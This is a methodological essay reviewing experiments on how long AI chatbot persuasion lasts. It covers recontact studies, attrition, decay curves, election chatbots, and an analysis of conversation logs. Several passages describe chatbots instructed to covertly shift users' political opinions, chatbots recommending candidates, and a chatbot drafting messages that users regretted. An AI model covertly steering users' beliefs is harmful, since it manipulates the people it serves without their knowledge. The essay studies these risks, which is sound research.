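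Both effects in the fraction have sampling error. Suppose the 9-point effect has a standard error of 1 point and the 4-point effect has a standard error of 1.2 points, or 11% and 30% of the effects. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the fraction is about √(0.11² + 0.30²), or 32%. The 95% interval around 44% then runs from about 17% to 72%.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same people supply both answers, and this usually narrows the interval a little. Researchers can account for this by bootstrapping. They draw participants at random from their data, with replacement, recalculate both effects and the ratio, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the ratios. When the immediate effect is hard to distinguish from zero, no method gives a useful share, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost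 any result. In that case it is better to report the recontact effect in points.

Follow-ups also need far more people than most studies recruit. If 36% of an effect remains, detecting it takes nearly eight times as many participants (1/0.36²) as detecting the original effect. If 30% of participants don't return for the follow-up, the study has to start with eleven times as many.

### One and two months later

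In the first of their three large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The immediate effect had been about 9 points, and 36% of it remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another (p < 0.001 for both), or about 3 to 4 points. Some of the persuasion clearly lasted, but the exact share is much less certain. A p-value below 0.001 puts an estimate at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the 95% intervals could be as wide as about 15% to 57% and 17% to 67%, leaving aside any error in the immediate effect.

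Costello and colleagues, whose chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, reported that the effect had not diminished after two months. The immediate effect was 16.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. If the two-month estimate was equally precise, the share of the effect that remained was 100%, with a margin of about 25 percentage points either way. Even the low end of that range, about 75%, is well above the British estimates.

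The topic may explain the difference. Someone who has given up a conspiracy theory about the moon landings may hear nothing more about it for two months, whereas someone who has changed her mind about housing or immigration will soon hear arguments for her old view. Costello and colleagues' chatbot also answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which may have left them with fewer reasons to return to it. Both explanations are guesses, because the studies also differed in their participants, models and questions.

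Walter recontacted the participants in his Ukraine experiment after an average of 29 days, and 70.1% responded. The persuasive chatbot's effect was still statistically significant. With about 570 people, and assuming that answers varied as much as before, an estimate would have to be at least 0.16 points to reach significance, or about 40% of the immediate effect of 0.39. The share that truly lasted could be lower, because this minimum applies only to the estimate. The control chatbot had also reassured people about their opinions, so part of the lasting difference may come from that reassurance.

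### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. More than 2,300 American adults took part in late 2024, according to Polskie Radio. They rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, talked for several minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then answered the same questions again. Similar experiments followed in Canada in the week before the April 2025 federal election and in Poland in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. A smaller experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

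The three election experiments had no neutral control group. They compared two groups whose chatbots argued for opposing sides, so the treatment effect is the gap between those groups. The table gives that gap for voting intentions, in percentage points. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.

| Election | Candidate | Gap between the two arms (95% interval) |
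|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

This design removes the effect of discussing an election with an AI, because every participant did so. But it makes each chatbot look more persuasive than it would if compared with an ordinary chat. Among Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5.0 points, and much of the remaining 8.4-point gap came from the other chatbot reducing support for him.

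In other arms, the chatbots couldn't cite facts. Science in Poland reports that the effect was smaller in these arms, by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The chatbots with and without facts were trying to persuade people about the same candidates, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of what the chatbots wrote than comparing chatbots that backed opposing candidates.

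### A third of the effect, or perhaps none

Lin and colleagues report persistence only for the American presidential experiment, so nobody knows how much of the larger Canadian and Polish effects lasted. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, puts the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third remaining a month later. It treats this persistence as an answer to critics who suspect that such shifts are volatile.

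Lin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect lasted with a regression, not by comparing the two arms at recontact. The regression used each person's change during the chat to predict their change from the first rating to the recontact rating, holding the first rating constant. They interpret the slope, 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44), as the fraction of the effect that persisted, or about a third.

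A slope like this can appear when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose each answer is a settled opinion plus a fresh random error, all three answers are equally spread out, and any two of them correlate at r. The slope is then

(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r),

which is 0.47 when r is 0.9. The reason is that one answer is an imperfect guide to what a person thinks. If a woman says 50 and then 56, her settled opinion is probably a little above what the 50 alone would suggest, so her answer a month later will probably be higher too. The regression would count this as persuasion that lasted.

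The simulations that Lin and colleagues use to support their method can't reveal the problem, because they add random error only to the recontact answer. Every change during a simulated chat is therefore an effect of the chat, whereas some of the change measured in real surveys is random error.

Lin and colleagues also compared the two arms directly and found that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, or perhaps 0.6 points on the 100-point scale. This share was not significantly different from zero (p > 0.1), so its 95% interval is at least as wide as −5% to 57%. The remaining share of the effect on how likely people were to vote at all was 42% among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters, and neither differed significantly from zero.

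Their results for voting intentions show how noisy the follow-up was. The gap in intentions to vote for Harris was 3.06 points straight after the chat and 2.97 at recontact, while the gap for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04. Persuasion is unlikely to have lasted almost fully for one candidate and almost disappeared for the other in the same election.

Lin and colleagues correctly point out that the direct comparison has little statistical power, since the effect has shrunk and some participants have dropped out. An effect may well have persisted, but showing that would take a larger sample. A regression can't show it if it can give a positive result without any persuasion.

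### Eighteen weeks

In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for much longer. 632 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk rated legalizing the buying and selling of kidneys from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). In four arms, GPT-3.5 argued for legalization, using a different kind of argument in each, such as moral duties or a story. A control group wrote a short paragraph explaining their own view, which took about as long as the chat. This controls for reflecting on the topic, but not for contact with an AI.

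Sheen kept the control group throughout. The table compares its average change with that of the four chatbot arms combined.

| Time of rating | People remaining | Difference between arms, in SDs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 632 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The chatbot and control groups no longer differed significantly at seven or eighteen weeks. Sheen nevertheless concludes that attitudes were still changed at eighteen weeks, because the chatbot group's average had risen significantly from baseline (3.95 to 4.27, p = 0.012) and the control group's had not (3.61 to 3.57, p = 0.83). But separate tests within each group don't show whether the groups changed by different amounts. About 267 people remained in the chatbot group and about 85 in the control group, so the same rise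 could easily be significant in the chatbot group but not in the control group.

The difference between the two changes is 0.36 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.85, calculated from the reported test statistic. The immediate effect was around 0.6 points, so these data are compatible with the effect lasting in full or disappearing entirely.

Sheen's finding that only stories still worked at seven weeks has the same weakness. The rise was barely significant for stories (p = 0.045) and narrowly missed significance for utilitarian arguments (p = 0.08), and the five groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed (p = 0.77).

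The results of most of these follow-ups differ less than their headlines suggest. The intervals are approximate, and each study measured the share of the change that lasted against a different control.

| Study | Time to recontact | Share retained | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36% and 42% | At widest, 15% to 57% and 17% to 67% |
| Walter | 29 days on average | Probably 40% or more | Lower limit just above zero or higher |
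| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | 26% | At least as wide as −5% to 57% |
| Sheen | Eighteen weeks | Unclear | Below zero to above 100% |
| Costello and colleagues | Two months | About 100% | Perhaps 75% to 125% |

A true share of about 40% after a month would fit the first three. Only the conspiracy study clearly points to something higher.

### People who don't come back

Lin and colleagues lost 16% of their participants before the follow-up, Walter 30% and Sheen 45%. Losing people at random only makes the estimate less precise, but if those who came to resent the persuasive chatbot skip the follow-up, its effect will look more durable than it was.

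Lee bounds, a trimming method that the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, show how much uneven dropout could change the result. Sheen's test statistics imply that about 54% of the chatbot group and 61% of the control group were still taking part at eighteen weeks. To equalize these rates, the method would trim 12% of the remaining control group, or about ten people.

The changes had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, removing the ten control participants whose scores rose most would lower that group's average by about 0.45 points, and removing the ten whose scores fell most would raise it by the same amount. The 0.36-point difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.81, even before allowing for sampling error. The seven-percentage-point gap in dropout may be due to chance, but it is large enough to put the effect in doubt.

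In the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee for Lin and colleagues' paper asked how many people had dropped out after a month, and whether people willing to keep talking to an AI might also be easier for it to persuade. Lin and colleagues reran their regression assuming that everyone who dropped out had returned to their first rating, which reduced the slope from 0.34 to 0.25. They call this assumption very conservative. It is harsh about how long persuasion lasts, but it doesn't account for people who turned against the chatbot's candidate, and the regression still has the flaw described earlier. If dropout were equal in both arms, the same assumption would reduce the 26% in the direct comparison to about 22%.

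Walter checked whether the people who came back had initially responded unusually strongly to the chatbot, and found that the immediate effect was nearly identical among them and in the full sample. This check can't show whether the people who didn't come back kept their new opinions as well as those who did.

### Memory, news and familiar surveys

A participant whose answer moved from 50 to 60 during the experiment may remember the 60 and repeat it a week later to be consistent. Subtracting the control arm doesn't remove this problem, because control participants who repeat their own earlier answers help to preserve the gap. Researchers can skip the post-chat question for a random part of each arm. Those people have no post-chat answer to remember, so if the effect at recontact is just as large among them, it isn't explained by people repeating that answer.

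In a second experiment, Sheen asked people a week later to recall the ratings they had given and an argument they had heard. People with vivid memories of the chat had changed their views more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. But changing one's mind could make a conversation memorable, so vividness may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

The effects of news mostly cancel out if researchers recontact both arms at the same time, but news can still change what a question means. The middle option on Walter's scale was to keep support for Ukraine at its current level. If that level changes between surveys, a person whose view hasn't changed may have to pick a different number.

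Demand effects can recur in follow-up surveys. A person who recognises the layout may remember that a chatbot once argued with her about kidneys, and guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Sheen's one-week survey probably made this worse. After the attitude question, it asked people in the chatbot arms whether the AI had seemed to be persuading or manipulating them. Unlike the control group, those participants had therefore been prompted to think about the chatbot's motives before the later follow-ups.

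Demand effects matter more at recontact than right after the chat because less of the measured effect remains. Walter's immediate effect was about 0.42 standard deviations, roughly three times the average bound of 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues estimated for demand effects. If 40% of Walter's effect remained after a month, it would be 0.17, barely above that bound.

Walter therefore disguised his follow-up. The invitation came from a different researcher account on Prolific, the survey had a new header, layout and colours, and filler questions surrounded the one about Ukraine. Participants had little reason to connect it with the earlier study, and so little reason to give the answer its author might want. The disguise also helps reduce dropout, because people who disliked the chatbot are less likely to recognise the survey and avoid it.

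Some participants may still have remembered the key question, since it had the same wording in both surveys. Researchers can ask at the end of the follow-up whether it reminded participants of an earlier survey, and check whether the effect is larger among those who say yes.

### The shape of the decay

Researchers who measure an effect only straight after the chat and a month later can tell how much it has faded, but not when. Suppose an effect falls from 10 points to 4 in a month. It may lose the same fraction every day, halving about every 23 days, which would leave about 1.6 points after another month. Or most of it may vanish within days, leaving 4 points that stay.

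| Time after the chat | Steady fractional loss | Quick drop, then level |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 8.1 points | About 4 points |
| One month | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Three months | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Six months | 0.04 points | 4.0 points |

A third measurement at one week would separate these two cases, because they differ there by about 4 points. A fourth at three months would test whether the later part of the curve is flat, since an effect can fall quickly in the first week and then keep falling slowly. A campaign could use the early measurement to judge how close to polling day the chat has to be, and the late one to judge whether a chat in spring still has any effect in autumn.

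Sheen's thesis can't establish that the effect faded, or how quickly any fading happened. The four estimates after the chat drop quickly and then level off, at 0.42, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.13 standard deviations. But each has a margin of error of around 0.2 either way, and the difference between the arms did not change significantly over the eighteen weeks (p = 0.74). Adding more time points helps only if enough people are measured at each one.

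All these curves describe what happens after a single conversation. If someone talks to the same chatbot repeatedly over eight weeks, it may shift her opinion again before the previous shift has faded, so the effect could build up even if each shift fades quickly.

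## Field experiments and records of ordinary use

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, looked for this kind of build-up in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third did the same, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

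According to Kalla's abstract, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the two effects would be about 0.85 and 9 points. The larger one is close to the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the covert chatbot's small effect.

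The abstract gives no margins of error, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. Assuming three equal arms, no dropout and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last answers, the 95% interval around 0.034 would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. So the covert chatbot may have had no effect, and even the top of the interval is a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

The two treatments differ in more than secrecy. The unmodified chatbot would also have discussed the policy with anyone who asked, so subtracting its arm from the covert arm leaves the effect of the instruction to persuade (T − G in the four-arm notation). The effect of the open conversation also includes the effect of discussing the policy at all, since most people in the comparison arm presumably never did so at length. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an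 argument made in week two. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect.

### Assignment and exposure

The figure of 0.034 is the effect of being assigned to the covert chatbot. It averages over everyone in the arm, including people who never mentioned the policy and so never heard an argument about it. The effect of exposure is the change in those who did hear one. If the covert chatbot otherwise behaved like the unmodified one, then

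effect of assignment = share exposed × average effect on people exposed.

The same relation applied to the phone calls about voting, which many households never answered. Kalla's abstract doesn't give the share of people exposed, and very different combinations of that share and the effect on those exposed would produce the same average.

| Share of the covert arm exposed | Effect on people exposed, in SDs |
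|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.68 |

The covert arguments could have been as persuasive as the open conversation if about one participant in eleven discussed the policy, but were about a tenth as persuasive if everyone did. Rare exposure seems likely, because few people regularly bring up economic policy with a chatbot, but exposure could also have been common and slight. In the British experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so three claims per person, which a chatbot could easily work into its answers over eight weeks, would be enough to produce an effect of 0.85 points.

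If exposure was rare, a chatbot that brought up the policy unprompted might be far more influential, but if the arguments were weak even when people heard them, raising the policy more often might achieve little.

Conversation logs from both arms would help to separate the two. Researchers would identify everyone who mentioned the policy before the chatbot had said anything about it. The two chatbots behave alike up to that point, so the same sort of people should raise the policy in either arm. Comparing the final opinions of only these people would give the effect of exposure. If 10% of participants raised the policy, the comparison would involve about 105 people per arm and have a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations. Dividing the whole-arm effect by 10% would estimate the same quantity, but with a margin of about 0.5.

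The logs could also show how many claims each person read and how long before the final survey they read them. But comparing people who read many claims with people who read few would be misleading. People who keep disagreeing prolong the argument, so long exposure would be associated with little persuasion even if the arguments worked. To measure the effect of additional exposure, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by asking a randomly chosen half of each arm to discuss the policy in the fourth week.

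Secrecy probably did little to weaken the covert chatbot, since telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a test of this in assigned conversations about conspiracy theories, where the standard persuasive chatbot lowered belief by about 11 points. Telling participants beforehand made the effect an estimated 1.8 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments weakened the effect sharply.

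Another chatbot in that study, which kept its replies short, wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no clear loss of effect. This is weak evidence that brevity doesn't explain Kalla's result, because those conversations still averaged 588 words and nearly 18 claims, much more than a passing remark about taxes.

### Reaching people outside a study

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into openly persuasive conversations. The dispute is about how many people would have such conversations without being paid, not whether those conversations can persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign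 advertisements.

An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. The paper also estimates the cost of persuasion when a campaign has to pay to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the results as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot might suggest. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

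Figures from real campaigns support this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* says one Democratic firm reported sending over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and AI agents. That is about one conversation for every 86 messages, although the share of voters who replied may be higher, since some probably received several messages. If 1.2% of the people contacted had a conversation and each moved by 9 points, the average movement among everyone contacted would be 0.1 points. David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy and election experiments, has pointed out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

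Eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared outside them. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 fit this argument. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, most of them Republican, but the Democrats won by a landslide. Foreign influence campaigns also struggled to find an audience. For example, three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

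Election results are weak evidence about persuasion. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and the advertisements were static messages, not conversations. A landslide could easily hide an effect of a point or two, and experts told CNA that some foreign activity may not have come to light. Kalla's experiment supports Tadepalli's claim better than the midterms do, because it has a control group.

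### Many users, other topics and more active steering

An effect of 1 percentage point could still matter if it applied to enough people. Among 10 million users, it would change 100,000 answers, which is more than the margin of victory in many elections. The net gain for one side would probably be smaller, because Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each participant held, while someone trying to win a vote would push everybody the same way. If half the users already agreed, only the other half could change sides, and the gain would be 50,000. The uncertainty in the estimate is also multiplied by 10 million, so the true number could be zero or several times larger.

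Scale also weakens the argument about attention. A campaign that texts strangers has to get them talking, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. The company still has to get onto the right subject, and it could instruct the chatbot to raise it instead of waiting for users to do so. Kalla's experiment didn't test this. More active steering would increase exposure, but users might notice it and leave.

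Hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is already about the subject. Salvi and colleagues found this with a chatbot that secretly promoted eBooks to people who had come to choose one, though the result is weaker evidence about political persuasion than about shopping.

The strength of the instructions matters too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots told to argue for a side clearly moved people's opinions, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The margin of error for the informational conversations was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding.

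People may also be easier to persuade on subjects where they have no settled view. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and found that chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Kalla's chatbot argued only against views people already held. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a covert chatbot might get supporters to act even if it hardly changes anyone's opinion.

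None of these experiments addresses Kalla's main point, because they all assigned people to the relevant conversation. Multiplying a survey effect by the number of people who use a chatbot doesn't give the chatbot's influence on a country. But Kalla's result covers only one policy and one cautious way of steering, and it doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak in people who receive it.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

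Exposure depends on what people ask chatbots and what they get back. In an October 2026 Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information. In a Yale study that month, 36% of about 2,500 participants asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate, according to the Arabic news report *دراسة أميركية* in Asharq Al-Awsat. The higher figure doesn't describe voters in general, because the Yale participants all used chatbots at least weekly already and were taking part in a study.

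*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers checked the chatbot's answers directly. Just before the midterms, 160 people in five states sent a fixed set of questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI models rated the answers and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further toward the user's party.

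The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, asking whom the person should have voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). The Yale study found much higher rates once users had shared their political views, with ChatGPT recommending a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

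The type of conversation probably explains much of this gap. The Princeton questions mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could explain their positions over several turns. An audit with fixed questions may therefore greatly underestimate how often chatbots recommend candidates to people who talk to them at length. Switching memory on and off shows how memory affects ChatGPT's answers, but not how the answers affect readers. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

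### What conversation logs can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of what people ask when no researcher has prompted them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to inaccurate beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. After purely technical exchanges were filtered out, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

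| Possible result of the conversation | Rated severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Rates also varied by subject, from close to zero in software development to about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

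Logs are useful for finding rare events that an average treatment effect would miss. If one user in a thousand moved by 2 standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.002 standard deviations, too small for an experiment the size of Kalla's to detect. Assuming 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one severe case per 1,300 conversations would mean about 77,000 such cases daily.

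When harmful conversations are rare, even a small error rate in the ratings can cause a large error in their estimated number. Suppose the rating model flags 1 conversation in 1,300 as severe, but also wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 2,000. About two thirds of the flagged conversations would then be harmless.

In the logs, some users wrote that the chatbot had opened their eyes, and went on to send confrontational messages or end relationships. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that users generally asked for these verdicts and scripts, and that Claude complied rather than pushing in a direction of its own. Much of what the logs record is therefore closer to ordinary on-topic chat than to targeted persuasion.

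Even the most striking of these remarks doesn't show what the conversation changed. A woman who asks Claude to write an angry message to her sister may already have decided to send one, and her own version might have been worse. A man who thanks the chatbot for confirming a conspiracy theory may have believed it just as firmly beforehand. In the notation for treatment effects, a log contains at most some evidence about Y(1), the outcome after the conversation. It contains no evidence about Y(0), the outcome had the conversation not happened, and collecting more logs wouldn't provide any.

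User ratings can't supply it either. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The thumbs-up rate fell below usual when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that wasn't true to them, but it stayed high when they appeared to have acted on false beliefs. These figures include only people who chose to leave feedback, and someone whose message was well received may have had no reason to return.

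Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models may have changed, more people may have begun to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly confirm harm from these records and suggests randomised trials as a next step. For example, a company could give a random half of consenting users a version of the chatbot that asks what they want to say before it drafts a personal message. A month later, it could ask both groups, including people who had stopped using the chatbot, which messages they had sent and whether they regretted them.
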